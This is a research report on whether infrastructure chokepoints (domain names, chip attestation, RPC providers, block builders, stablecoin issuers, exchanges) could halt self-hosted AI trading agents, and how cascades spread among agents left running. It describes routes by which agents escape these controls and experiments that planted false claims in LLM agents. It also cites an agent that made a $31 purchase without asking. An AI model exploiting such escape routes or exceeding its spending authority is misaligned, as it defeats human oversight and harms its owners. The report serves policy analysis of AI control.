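The domain name system (DNS) translates a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. One company, Verisign, runs the master list of names ending in .com. If it removed a name, the website would become unreachable within about two days, as other computers' saved copies expired. This would target a seller fairly precisely, because a name usually belongs to only one. But two agents that have each other's numerical addresses can connect without DNS. Blocking through DNS would mainly affect an agent as a customer, if it could no longer find the websites it buys from.

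Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can withhold new downloads and updates, but not the copies an agent already has.

An agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE) depends on the chip's maker, usually Intel or AMD, or Nvidia for graphics chips. Anyone who checks an attestation needs the maker's certificate for that chip and its list of chips and software versions that are no longer trustworthy. If Intel added a chip to the list, the program inside would keep running and could still sign payments. But parties that check attestations would stop trusting it, and a key management system might refuse to give the key to a restarted copy. These effects could take hours or weeks, depending on how often each party downloads the list. Intel also can't easily target one agent. Its current system doesn't require the party checking an attestation to send it to Intel, so Intel may never learn which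 program is running.

An ordinary self-hosted agent needs no attestation, but the markets it trades in depend heavily on trusted execution environments (TEEs). Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing was involved in building nearly half of Ethereum's blocks by August 2026. According to *Boost+*, Base has adopted a system that runs its block builder inside a TEE. Withdrawing attestations could therefore disrupt trading for everybody while the agent keeps running on its owner's computer.

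### What two outages stopped

On October 20, 2025, a DNS failure hit a database service that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, runs in northern Virginia. Rekt's *We Have a Centralization Issue* puts the start at 3:11 a.m. Eastern time. Infura, an RPC provider, stopped answering requests for Ethereum and six other networks, and many MetaMask wallet users couldn't send transactions, even though Ethereum's validators kept adding blocks.

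Base said the failure had reduced its capacity, according to CryptoSlate's *How today’s AWS glitch took down Coinbase*, so Rekt's claim that the six other networks "went dark" is too strong for Base at least. The Defiant's *AWS Outage Takes Down Coinbase* adds that people reportedly couldn't move funds between Base and Ethereum through LayerZero, a service that connects blockchains. The outage was still affecting Coinbase and the broker Robinhood nine hours after it began, Weiss (2025) reported for Fortune.

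The outage's effect on an agent would have depended on its suppliers. An agent on a rented server in that AWS region might have stopped altogether. An agent that ran on its owner's computer and used Infura would have kept running, but it couldn't have made payments until it switched to another RPC provider. If it had run its own Ethereum node, it could have sent ether throughout the outage. CryptoSlate's *Why did MetaMask show $0 on Ethereum when AWS went offline?* suggests wallets may now prompt people to choose their own RPC providers instead of relying on a single default.

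*SoK: A Stratified Approach to Blockchain Decentralization* (2022) describes two earlier Infura failures, an outage in 2020 and a faulty setting in 2022 that left people unable to reach their wallets. It also cites an estimate that 5% to 10% of Ethereum nodes relied on Infura in 2018. That figure is too old to use today, and current shares are hard to establish because the providers' traffic isn't public. An RPC provider can block transactions more selectively than an internet provider can, because it sees which wallet sent a transaction and which contract it is for. Two large RPC providers used this ability against Tornado Cash within days of the sanctions.

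The second outage began at 11:20 UTC on November 18, 2025, at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces it to a change in a database's permissions. CryptoSlate's *The internet is still broken* says Cloudflare serves around 19% of all websites. The websites of the exchanges Kraken and BitMEX were down for about three hours. Rekt's *When the Web Goes Dark* lists Coinbase and Etherscan, a site for looking up Ethereum transactions, among the affected sites, but Spirkovski, in *Cloudflare Outage Resolved After Disrupting BitMEX and Kraken Front-Ends*, says Coinbase had no disruption. Coinbase's pages may have failed for only some visitors. Both accounts agree that Binance was unaffected and that trading on blockchains continued.

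An agent that bought web data might have been unable to reach any seller that morning, even with a working model and a funded wallet. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that some Cloudflare customers temporarily moved their sites elsewhere, but many couldn't. Cloudflare could also block only agents from the sites it protects, since it already tries to tell bots from people there. It wouldn't need access to the agents themselves, but it would sometimes block a person by mistake.

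*Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), written for a research center at the University of Cambridge, notes that neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum went down in any cloud outage of 2025. The software bug that tripped Ethereum's circuit breaker that December did more harm to the network than the Amazon or Cloudflare outages. Those two outages mainly hit the intermediaries that a halt would also rely on, so they would have interrupted much of agent commerce but little of the part that a halt would leave running.

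### A host that refused

An outage is an imperfect model of a company refusing service. During an outage, the company is trying to restore service, so many customers wait instead of moving. Customers who have lost service for good have to find another supplier, as happened in 2022 when the German hosting company Hetzner cut off the operators of Solana's computers.

Hetzner had said by August 23 that customers couldn't use its servers for cryptocurrency. On November 2 it shut down the Solana validators it hosted but left Ethereum's running, although its rule covered both. Ju and colleagues report that validators with 19.8% of Solana's active stake (the tokens that validators commit as security) went offline that day. Solana kept running because it needs about two-thirds of the stake to confirm transactions, and it still had about 80%.

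To measure the damage, Ju and colleagues used entropy, which is higher when more validators produce blocks in more equal shares. A network with an entropy of *H* bits is as spread out as one with 2^*H* equal validators. The shutdown lowered Solana's entropy by about 0.38 bits compared with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and

2^(−0.38) ≈ 0.77

so the loss was equivalent to losing 23% of those equal validators. Entropy recovered in about 49 days. Bitcoin took more than six months to recover from China's mining ban. The explanation Ju and colleagues offer is that miners had to ship specialized machines to other countries, whereas holders of Solana's tokens could assign them to validators on other hosts within hours. The two events differed in other ways, so this comparison can't prove the explanation.

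The episode shows that a hosting company can pick out one kind of program and remove it in a day, which would seriously threaten an agent on a rented server. But a refusal to host has little lasting effect on a network until it covers more than a third of the stake, and then it stops payments for everyone.

### Who decides what goes into a block?

Base has a single sequencer, which can immediately exclude a wallet's transactions and so make its x402 payments on Base fail. Base's rules also let people submit transactions through Ethereum, and these take effect within about 12 hours even if the sequencer tries to exclude them. A wallet's owner could still rescue savings this way, but the delay is much too long for a trade.

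Ethereum has many more participants, although a few builders assemble most of its blocks. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) finds that three builders produced about 90% of blocks between October 2024 and August 2025. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (Spiesberger and Hartenstein, 2026) puts the share of the largest two at more than 80% in 2024 and 2025. By June 2026 the top three had changed, and they were producing 96% of the blocks that came from builders. Even so, they may not be an effective chokepoint, because validators choose whose block to use and can build their own. Sanctions have already tested how well refusing transactions works under those conditions.

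After the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, several of the relays between builders and validators promised to exclude its transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that these relays initially supplied more than 80% of relayed blocks. By a broader count, which includes blocks that validators built themselves, parties that meant to comply with the sanctions made 46% of Ethereum's blocks.

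Excluded transactions didn't disappear, because they stayed in the waiting area for the next block. If a share *f* of blocks excludes a transaction and a different validator gets each turn at random,

average wait in blocks = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

With *f* at 46%, the average wait is 1.85 blocks instead of one, or 85% longer. This is close to the increase described earlier for Tornado Cash transactions, from 16 to 29 seconds. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) measured a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions, 68% longer than the 8.87 seconds for others. Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?* reports that Vitalik Buterin used the same arithmetic at the time. If 80% of validators excluded a transaction, it would still get in after five blocks on average, or about a minute.
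299 out of every 300 blocks would have to exclude it to delay it by an hour on average.

The filters also missed some sanctioned transactions at every relay that had promised to comply. The Treasury added new addresses on November 8, 2022, but Flashbots' relay didn't update its list until November 10. According to *Regulating decentralized systems* (2024), net flows into most of Tornado Cash's pools eventually exceeded their pre-sanctions levels.

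### Why the largest validators didn't filter

Ethereum's resistance to censorship depended partly on what a few large companies chose to do. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, studied the ten largest proposers, the validators or groups of validators that put forward the most blocks. Together they accounted for over half of all blocks. The largest two, with about 40%, continued to accept blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions. From August 2023, nearly all of these blocks came from one builder, Titan.

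The large proposers don't seem to have accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions for the money, since those blocks paid them 15% to 23% less than other blocks. They could also have filtered them easily, because they could see which builder a block came from and builders' policies were predictable. The researchers conclude that the large proposers valued an open network for its own sake. If so, new management or a serious enough legal threat could change their policy, though the remaining validators would still let transactions through after a delay.

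This evidence conflicts with a theoretical result suggesting that excluding a transaction is cheap. Spiesberger and Hartenstein assume that everyone who assembles blocks will accept any bribe that pays more than the transaction's own tip. In that case, keeping a typical transaction out of a block in late 2025 took a bribe of about €0.10, so delaying it for an hour would cost about €30. But if proposers with 40% of blocks refused the bribe, as the largest two effectively did when they accepted lower fees, the transaction would wait 2.5 blocks on average, or 30 seconds.

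Ethereum's developers are also trying to make exclusion harder. Under FOCIL, which they had scheduled for late 2026, a committee of validators lists transactions that the block must include. Spiesberger and Hartenstein calculate that bribing the whole committee would still cost less than €2 per block. They propose that each builder publish the transactions it leaves out, and that the next builder include them or lose the entire reward for its block. They estimate that this would raise the cost of a long exclusion about tenfold. Either change would make it harder for builders to block agents, because the rules would protect an agent's panic sale as much as a dissident's donation.

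A short delay can still matter. In an example from Spiesberger and Hartenstein, an order to sell when a price falls to a set level gets a worse price with each block it misses. Delaying such sales might slow a cascade, but a builder that delayed every transaction from unfamiliar wallets would also hold up borrowers trying to repay loans in time to avoid liquidation.

Some blockchains lack Ethereum's fallback. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) describes how BNB Smart Chain accepts bids only from approved builders, which routinely drop transactions that lower their profits. Whoever approves the builders has more leverage there. But an agent can move to another network unless its money is stuck on the current one.

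### The Bank of England staff argument

The money an agent spends may be easier to control than the machines it uses. Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations, argues this in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank's staff blog, written in a personal capacity. Payments can be counted, and the few institutions that handle most of them can already see and block transactions under rules on money laundering and sanctions. If agents come to rely on companies such as Visa and Stripe, withdrawing access could act as a kill switch. Even imperfect controls would be enough if they made unwanted activity difficult.

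Denton suggests registering the wallets that agents control, managing agents' connections to financial services more strictly, limiting what or how much they can buy, and flagging unusual transactions. Authorities could also prepare powers to refuse agents service in an emergency. He presents all these measures as reversible if agents turn out to be safer than feared. In his example, a journalist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. A $20 limit would have prevented that purchase whether the agent's model ran at OpenAI or on the journalist's own laptop.

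He expects the objection that agents can use crypto. He answers that most useful economic activity still passes through regulated finance, and that an agent with crypto eventually has to exchange it for ordinary money. He adds that decentralized networks tend to develop large intermediaries anyway.

Agent payments so far support much of this. x402 has no central operator, yet nearly all its value is in USDC and most sellers rely on one facilitator. An agent that needs a new graphics card or rented server will usually have to deal with a company that wants dollars. But Ethereum's block builders show that concentration doesn't always bring control. Two or three companies built most of the blocks, yet a sanctioned payment still went through in under a minute because validators could get blocks from other sources. A large intermediary can block its customers only if they can't find an alternative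 in time.

Payments in ether between two agents also avoid the controls. Neither agent has to register its wallet, and an exchange sees the money only when somebody cashes it in, which could be months later or never. Denton could fairly reply that such an economy is tiny and offers little to buy.

His argument works less well for a falling market. Suppose a self-hosted agent and a thousand others each sell $10,000 of ether for USDC in a pool. Circle could freeze the proceeds that evening, and exchanges could refuse the agents' deposits for years, but by then the sales would have pushed down the price and triggered other people's liquidations. Control over money limits what an agent can gain and buy over weeks, but it would have to be applied before a sale to stop that sale from spreading losses. Of Denton's proposals, only the limits and emergency powers could do that, and only where the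 trade goes through a company that applies them.

### When is a dependency also a brake?

The table shows what each layer could contribute to a halt. The times don't include deciding to refuse and identifying whom to refuse, which may take the company much longer.

| Layer | Who could refuse | What the agent could use instead | Time to take effect | Can it single out an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
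| Electricity | Usually one grid operator per address | Solar panels and a battery | Minutes to hours | Only by address |
| Chips | Nvidia and TSMC dominate AI servers | Chips it already has | Years | No |
| Internet access and routing | A few providers per address; tens of thousands of networks in all | Another provider, including mobile or satellite | Minutes | Only by address |
| Domain names | One registry for each ending; Verisign for .com | Numerical addresses | Up to about two days | Yes, if it has a name |
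| Model and software downloads | Hugging Face, GitHub | Existing copies | No effect on a running agent | No |
| Attestation for TEEs | Intel, AMD, Nvidia | A computer without a TEE | Hours to weeks | By chip, not by program |
| RPC providers | A few large ones; no reliable current shares | Another provider or its own node | Seconds | Yes, by wallet |
| Base's sequencer | One operator | Ethereum, after up to 12 hours, or another network | Under a second | Yes, by wallet |
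| Ethereum's builders | Three with 96% of builder-made blocks (June 2026) | Other builders, or validators' own blocks | Next block | By wallet, but it only causes a delay |
| Ethereum's validators | Ten largest proposers with over half of blocks (2020–2023) | The remaining validators | Next block | By wallet, but it only causes a delay |
| Stablecoin issuers | Mainly Circle and Tether | Ether or bitcoin | Minutes to hours | Yes, by wallet |
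| Exchanges | Several large ones, including Binance and Coinbase | Pools and direct payments | Minutes | Yes, by customer |

Every self-hosted agent needs electricity, but cutting the power is a poor way to stop agents in a market emergency. Suppose an internet or power company has a million customers and 1,000 of them run self-hosted agents. If the company doesn't know which ones, it would have to cut off 999 other customers for each one running an agent. No company would do that to prevent a fall in token prices, and a government that ordered it would probably cause more harm than the cascade.

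A ban on chip sales could shrink the population of self-hosted agents over several years, which may be worth doing for other reasons, but it would be too slow to affect a cascade that ends within days. Ethereum's validators could in principle act within seconds. If validators with more than a third of the stake stopped working, the network could no longer finalize transactions, but that would disrupt everyone's payments, including the loan repayments that might have limited the damage.

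Companies that can refuse a particular wallet also need to know that an agent controls it. A compliance officer with an hour to decide would face Hodge's difficulty in telling agents from scripts. A wrong guess could freeze a person's savings or stop a liquidation bot that lenders depend on.

With better records, infrastructure operators could use some of these dependencies to stop agents. A grid operator with a list of the addresses where agents run could switch off those meters in minutes without cutting power to the neighbors. But such a list, like a register of owners' phone numbers, would mostly cover people who were willing to switch off their agents anyway.

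## How large would the unhalted share have to be to sustain a cascade?

If each failing agent would normally bring down three others, a cascade can continue after a halt only if more than a third of agents are still running. The figure of three is illustrative, because nobody has measured how failures spread among agents that trade with one another. A much smaller share could be enough if it includes the agents with the most contacts, or if the halt removes more buyers than sellers from a falling market.

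### One failure leads to another

Suppose an agent that sells price data starts sending out wrong prices. Three of its customers make bad decisions as a result and mislead three others each, and so on. The reproduction number, *R*, is then 3. If a halt leaves a random share *u* of agents running, each failure leads to only *u* × *R* more. One failure among the agents still running leads to

1 + *uR* + (*uR*)² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *uR*)

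failures in total, counting itself, as long as *uR* is below 1.

| Share still running | *uR* when *R* = 3 | Total failures from one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 40% | 1.2 | No limit |

Raising the unhalted share from 5% to 20% adds little more than one failure, while raising it from 20% to 30% adds more than seven. An error in estimating the share therefore matters much more near the limit of one third.

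With 40% of agents unhalted, a cascade could in theory grow without limit, but in practice it runs out of agents that haven't failed yet. If any agent can affect any other, and the number each one brings down varies by chance, a cascade that takes hold would reach about 31% of the agents still running, or 13% of all agents. A single failure would have about a 69% chance of dying out before it takes hold.

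The unhalted share matters more when the halt comes late. After five rounds with *R* = 3, 364 agents have failed, and the 243 newest failures haven't yet affected other agents. A halt that leaves 5% of agents running would then allow about two more failures, while one that leaves 30% running would allow about 656.

The reproduction number, *R*, depends on how many agents a failing agent reaches and on the chance that each of them accepts the error. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, connected six copies of the model Grok 4.3 and planted a false claim in one of them. That copy misled an average of 0.667 others when each copy had two contacts, 1.333 with four contacts, and 1.667 with five. In every case, a third of the copies that received the claim accepted it, so at that rate *R* = 3 would take nine contacts.

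That third came from the design of the experiment, though. The researchers told each copy how reliable its own source was and how reliable the false report was, and the model always chose the one with the higher number. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that this tests whether the model follows instructions, not how easily it believes a mistake. They also show that extra contacts raise *R* only if an agent sends more messages in total, because an agent that divides the same number of messages among more contacts has less influence on each.

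### Agents with many contacts

Agents don't all have the same number of contacts. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, a few agents start an exceptionally large number of interactions, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026). An agent with many contacts, known as a hub, is both more likely to pick up a failure and able to pass it to more agents. In a random network,

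*R* = *T* × (average of *k*² ÷ average of *k* − 1)

where *k* is an agent's number of contacts and *T* is the chance that a failure passes along any one connection. The formula subtracts 1 because a failure doesn't go back to the agent it came from.

If 1,000 agents have ten contacts each and *T* is one third, *R* is 3, as before. If instead 900 of the agents have five contacts and the other 100 have 55, the average is still ten, but the average of *k*² rises from 100 to 325, and *R* rises to 10.5. If the halt stops agents at random, a cascade can then continue with just under 10% of them still running.

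Which agents the halt misses matters even more than how many it misses. If it stops only the 100 hubs, the remaining agents have an *R* of 0.6, and the cascade dies out with 90% of agents still running. If it stops every agent except the hubs, *R* is 9.9, and the 10% still running can easily sustain the cascade.

*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* examines an extreme case, in which a few hubs have so many connections that the average of *k*² grows without limit as the network grows. The paper found that an infection can persist in such a network however weakly it spreads. For agents, this would mean that any unhalted share, however small, could sustain a cascade if the unhalted agents were a random selection.

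*Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* qualifies this result, adding that an infection that spreads weakly reaches only an exponentially small part of the network, and that networks with fewer very large hubs behave like ordinary ones. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits May and Lloyd with pointing out that a finite network always has a positive threshold. A cascade among a finite number of agents would therefore still end if the unhalted share were small enough.

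Hubs matter within small teams of agents too. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) compared errors planted in a team's manager with errors planted in a worker. In teams built with the LangGraph framework, an error in the manager spread to the whole team every time.

A halt would probably stop many of the hubs in agent commerce, because a seller with thousands of customers needs servers and usually a known address. A single payment router also handles much of the identifiable trade on x402. Self-hosted agents that deal with a few known partners would have far fewer contacts. The main exception is a trading pool on a blockchain, which no company can switch off and affects everyone who uses its price.

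### When one failure isn't enough

A buyer that compares prices from ten sellers can ignore one wrong price, but it may go wrong if several sellers give the same wrong price. Watts's threshold model, from 2002, covers this kind of failure. An agent fails once at least a set fraction of its contacts have failed. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the condition under which a single failure can spread across a large random network:

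fraction needed < 1 ÷ average number of contacts

With ten contacts on average, the fraction of failed contacts needed to make an agent fail has to be below 10%, so one failed contact must be enough. Extra contacts protect an agent here because each failure is a smaller share of the total, whereas in the simple model they expose it to more failures.

A halt can take away the protection that healthy contacts provide. Suppose agents have ten contacts on average and each one fails when 20% of its contacts have failed. While all the agents are running, a single failure can't spread far. But if the halt leaves an agent with three contacts, one failure is a third of them, which is enough to make the agent fail. *Percolation on complex networks* (2021) explains that cascades need a level of connection between two limits. With too few connections a failure can't spread, and with too many most agents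 have enough healthy contacts to resist it. In this example, a single failure can set off a large cascade when between about 10% and 58% of agents are still running. Halting half of them would therefore make the network less safe, while halting 95% would stop the cascade.

This assumes that agents ignore halted contacts. An agent that depends on its contacts for data might treat a halted supplier as a failed one. Halting 70% of suppliers would then push almost every remaining agent past a 20% threshold at once. The halted agents could thus act as the initial failures that start a cascade. *Threshold-limited spreading in social networks with multiple initiators* (2013) finds that for any threshold below 100%, a large enough group of initial failures can trigger a cascade across the network.

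### Agents that fail together without contact

Agents that run the same model and receive the same input can also fail at the same moment without affecting one another. Suppose a halt leaves 500 agents running, all on one open-weight model, and a planted message makes 60% of them, or 300, fail at once. With *uR* at 0.15, the cascade that follows dies out quickly and adds only 53 more failures.

Different models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, about double the baseline predictions or more. For two closely related Llama models the figure was 97%. That is the nearest available evidence on two agents that share an open-weight model, though agents with different instructions and tools would probably agree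 less often.

The evidence from forecasting is similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o and models from Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer ones may differ, but at least two studies suggest that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

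Models sometimes agree on a wrong answer by chance, especially when one wrong option looks plausible. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this with 38 models and ten sets of tests. On their scale, 0 means no more shared failure than chance would produce and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models that produced the most similar text averaged 0.167, and pairs that produced the least similar text averaged 0.086. A varied population of models would therefore fail together less often than a uniform one, but still more often than chance.

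Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents doesn't cancel out shared mistakes. If *N* agents make trading errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ *N* + ρ × σ²

Only the first term depends on *N*, and it shrinks as *N* grows. In tests of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, the second term was about half of a single model's variance. A halt that leaves 50 agents running instead of 5,000 reduces the money behind a shared mistake, but all 50 can still make that mistake.

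Self-hosted agents may be more alike than hosted ones, since most owners can run only the few good models that fit on their machines. But owners also retrain and compress their models and write their own instructions, which can make the agents less alike. It is unknown which effect is larger.

### When a failure spreads through prices

Agents that never exchange messages can still harm one another by trading in the same market, because forced sales lower the price and lead to more forced sales. *Suffocating Fire Sales* (2020) models this loop as repeating until the market settles. Like the lending protocols described earlier, crypto exchanges force such sales automatically when the price moves too far against a borrower. According to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions this way within a few hours in October 2025.

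Let *g* be the fraction of a price fall that comes back as a further fall. If a 1% fall forces sales that push the price down another 0.8%, then *g* is 0.8 and

total fall = first fall × 1 ÷ (1 − *g*) = 1% × 5 = 5%

This is the same sum as in the simple contagion model, with *g* in place of *uR*. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) uses it to estimate how much of a market's activity is a reaction to its own earlier moves.

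A halt changes *g* in two ways. It leaves only a share *u* of the forced sellers, which lowers *g*. It also leaves only a share *d* of the market's depth, meaning the amount that traders can sell before the price drops by, say, 1%. With less depth, each sale moves the price further. The new fraction is

*g* × *u* ÷ *d*

and the loop becomes unstable when this reaches 1. The table uses *g* = 0.8 and *u* = 20%. Its last column takes a sale that would have lowered the price by 1% before the halt, without any feedback. The same sale would have led to a total fall of 5% if there had been no halt.

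| Depth remaining | New fraction | Total fall relative to first fall | Total fall from the example sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.16 | 1.2 times | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.32 | 1.5 times | 2.9% |
| 36% | 0.44 | 1.8 times | 5% |
| 25% | 0.64 | 2.8 times | 11% |
| 15% | 1.07 | Unstable | Falls until sellers run out or new buyers arrive |

In this illustration, a halt that stops 80% of forced sellers does more harm than good if it leaves less than 36% of the depth. The multiplier alone can mislead because the first fall also depends on depth. At 50% depth, the total fall is only 1.5 times the first fall, but the first fall is 2% instead of 1%.

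The unhalted share, *u*, is measured across everyone who would be forced to sell, including people and the exchanges' own liquidation programs, not just AI agents. If AI agents made up a tenth of forced sellers, halting every one of them would only reduce *u* to 90%.

### How strong is the feedback in a real market?

The best measurement of *g* so far is much lower than 0.8. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used the public trading records of the exchange Hyperliquid to study the October 2025 crash. In the first half hour, forced sales of $644 million reached the market. Over the next 15.7 hours the total rose only to $733 million, or 1.14 times as much, which implies that *g* was about 0.12. A separate calculation from price impact and forced sales gave at most about 0.2.

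Hyperliquid has a reserve that takes over failing positions directly, and it absorbed 63% of the forced sales after the crash began. If those sales had also reached the market and moved prices as much as the others did, *g* might have been roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The measurement also covers only one exchange. A fall there could have forced sales on Binance that then lowered prices on Hyperliquid, and Garcia Seuma leaves that feedback between exchanges to future work.

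Estimates based on the timing of trades tend to be higher. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) used that approach to argue that US markets had become more driven by their own feedback between 1998 and 2010. But when Garcia Seuma applied a timing method to a calm day on Hyperliquid, it gave about 0.56, while the direct calculation gave 0.03. Forced sales tend to cluster in time for reasons other than feedback, and the timing method counts some of that clustering as feedback.

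With *g* at 0.2 and 20% of forced sellers still active (*u* = 20%), the loop becomes unstable only if depth falls below 4% of normal. With all of them active, the threshold is 20%. Depth can fall a long way even without a halt. During the crashes he studied, the price impact quoted on Hyperliquid rose to between 3.2 and 9.1 times its usual level, equivalent to depth falling to between 31% and 11% of normal.

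The formula has also forecast poorly. Garcia Seuma estimated *g* before 157 price falls and found no sign that a higher value led to more amplification, although the test had about a 96% chance of detecting the effect the formula predicts. He concludes that severity depends on the size of the shock, where the liquidation prices lie and how much market depth disappears. The formula is therefore better for working out what a halt would change than for predicting the size of a particular crash.

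### Halting the buyers

A halt that applies to companies might stop more buyers than forced sellers. Many traders who buy during a fall use company accounts and servers, which those companies can switch off. But a liquidation on a lending protocol goes ahead as long as anyone can run a bot to trigger it. Even if only a small share of forced sellers remained, they would be selling into a market with very few buyers.

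Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a market where this effect is easy to see. They gave three language models control of 300 shares in 108 market situations and recorded each model's choices. They then created up to 800 simulated agents that made those choices with the same probabilities, each deciding every four minutes. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price fell below the asset's true value of $100 and sold whenever it rose above.

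In one test, a large outside seller pushed the price down by 9.2%. Adding 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model deepened the fall to 17.3%, because many of them sold once they had lost money. Halving the number of value buyers in a market with no agents had about the same effect, producing a fall of 18.4%. With both changes together, the price fell 31.6%.

Agents can also be the buyers. Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models in a simulated market and found that the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the models' share grew. The result reversed when every agent read commentary that wrongly claimed the asset was overvalued by 25% to 30%. In that case, when all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times that in a market of random traders. Each setting had only three to five runs, and the false commentary told agents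 to use the lower value, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real markets. Whoever orders a halt would need to know whether the agents were moving the price toward the asset's true value or away from it, and that might not be clear until later.

### Does a share tell us enough?

In another of Wang and Saxena's tests, some agents received a fake headline about a fraud investigation. The models sold in 77% to 100% of these cases, usually selling everything. The table shows how often the price fell by at least 5% with DeepSeek agents.

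| Agents in the market | Runs that crashed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

In this simulated market, the number of agents still trading, relative to the market's depth, matters more than the share left running. If a halt stopped three-quarters of 400 agents before the headline appeared, the remaining 100 would rarely cause a crash. If it stopped three-quarters of 2,000, the remaining 500 would cause one every time. The market resembled a thinly traded stock. In a market ten times as deep, it took between 2,000 and 3,000 agents to make a crash nearly certain.

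Self-hosted agents might be less synchronized than these because they run on different hardware and wake at different times. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 did in 97%. A mix of three models didn't prevent the headline crash with 400 agents, but it limited the fall in the outside-seller test to 12.8%, compared with 17.3% for DeepSeek alone, because one of the three never sold in response to a price drop alone.

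The size of the crash also depends on what agents do after a loss. When every agent sold after losing 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales pushed other agents past the same limit. When agents instead stopped trading at that limit, and were also barred from increasing their positions, they added nothing to the outside crash. The owner of a self-hosted agent could add such a rule without any company's help.

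### Several channels at once

Failures can spread through messages, shared suppliers and prices at the same time, and the combination may be worse than each channel would suggest on its own. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) simulated depositors at three banks modeled on those in the US bank runs of March 2023. In each round, depositors saw their bank's finances, the latest withdrawals and posts from their contacts, then decided whether to withdraw their money. The researchers switched the links between depositors on and off and recorded how often the second bank failed.

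| Links included | Runs in which the second bank failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| News from the first bank only | 5% |
| Contacts within each bank only | 5% |
| Shared depositors only | 20% |
| Shared depositors and contacts | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

Shared depositors carried the panic to the second bank, and contacts within that bank then spread it. Neither link had much effect alone. So an unhalted share that looks safe when the effects of messages and prices are calculated separately could still be dangerous when both operate together.

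These percentages come from 20 runs per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The runs belong to a set of 4,900 that Rajan and Ruaño report separately from their full simulation with a language model. That set probably used a faster fixed rule for depositors' decisions. The second bank did fail in the language-model run they describe in detail, but that is a single run.

### The missing measurements

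*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, says there are no studies of what happens to a market when large numbers of agents trade together. The later simulations partly fill that gap, but most of the numbers that determine whether a cascade would continue are still assumptions.

| Number | Closest evidence | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number | Six copies of one model that followed stated reliabilities | How ordinary mistakes spread among agents that buy and sell |
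| Number of contacts | Interactions on Moltbook | Who supplies and pays whom among self-hosted agents |
| Failure threshold | Theoretical models that assume a value | How many bad contacts a working agent can tolerate |
| Shared failures | Test questions and forecasts | Which models self-hosted agents run, and what would make them fail together |
| Price feedback | One exchange in one crash | The loop across all exchanges |
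| Depth after a halt | Price impact in past crashes | How much buying would disappear if companies halted their agents |

The reproduction number may be the easiest quantity to estimate before a real cascade. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes testing how each agent responds to errors and using the results to predict how errors spread through a group. Researchers could apply this method to trading agents, but they would still have to find out how self-hosted agents are connected.

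Brokers and exchanges could estimate how much market depth a halt would remove. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena, so it presumably knows which orders come from them. It could calculate what share of the buying during a fall came from those accounts.

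## What happened in past market cascades when only part of the market stopped?

Partial halts have had mixed results. In May 2010, prices recovered after a five-second pause in one futures market, but many shares kept falling because their usual buyers had left. In August 2015, hundreds of separate halts made it harder to tell what funds were worth. In October 2025, no one halted the crypto market, and most of the forced selling was over within about 40 minutes. A large part of the market kept trading in all three cases, so they can't show whether a small part could keep prices falling.

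| | May 6, 2010 | August 24, 2015 | October 10–11, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | One futures market for five seconds, then many market makers by their own choice | The same futures market for five minutes, then hundreds of shares and funds separately | No whole market, though some exchange functions failed |
| What kept trading | US shares and funds | Most funds, and late-opening shares on other exchanges | Nearly everything |
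| How large that part was | $56 billion of trades in 20 minutes | About 80% of exchange-traded products never halted | The whole market, including one on-chain exchange with a tenth to half of liquidations |
| Did it prolong the fall? | Not for the index, but some shares fell for up to 15 minutes longer | Probably for some funds, but not for the largest | No sign that the on-chain exchange did |

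### Five seconds in May 2010

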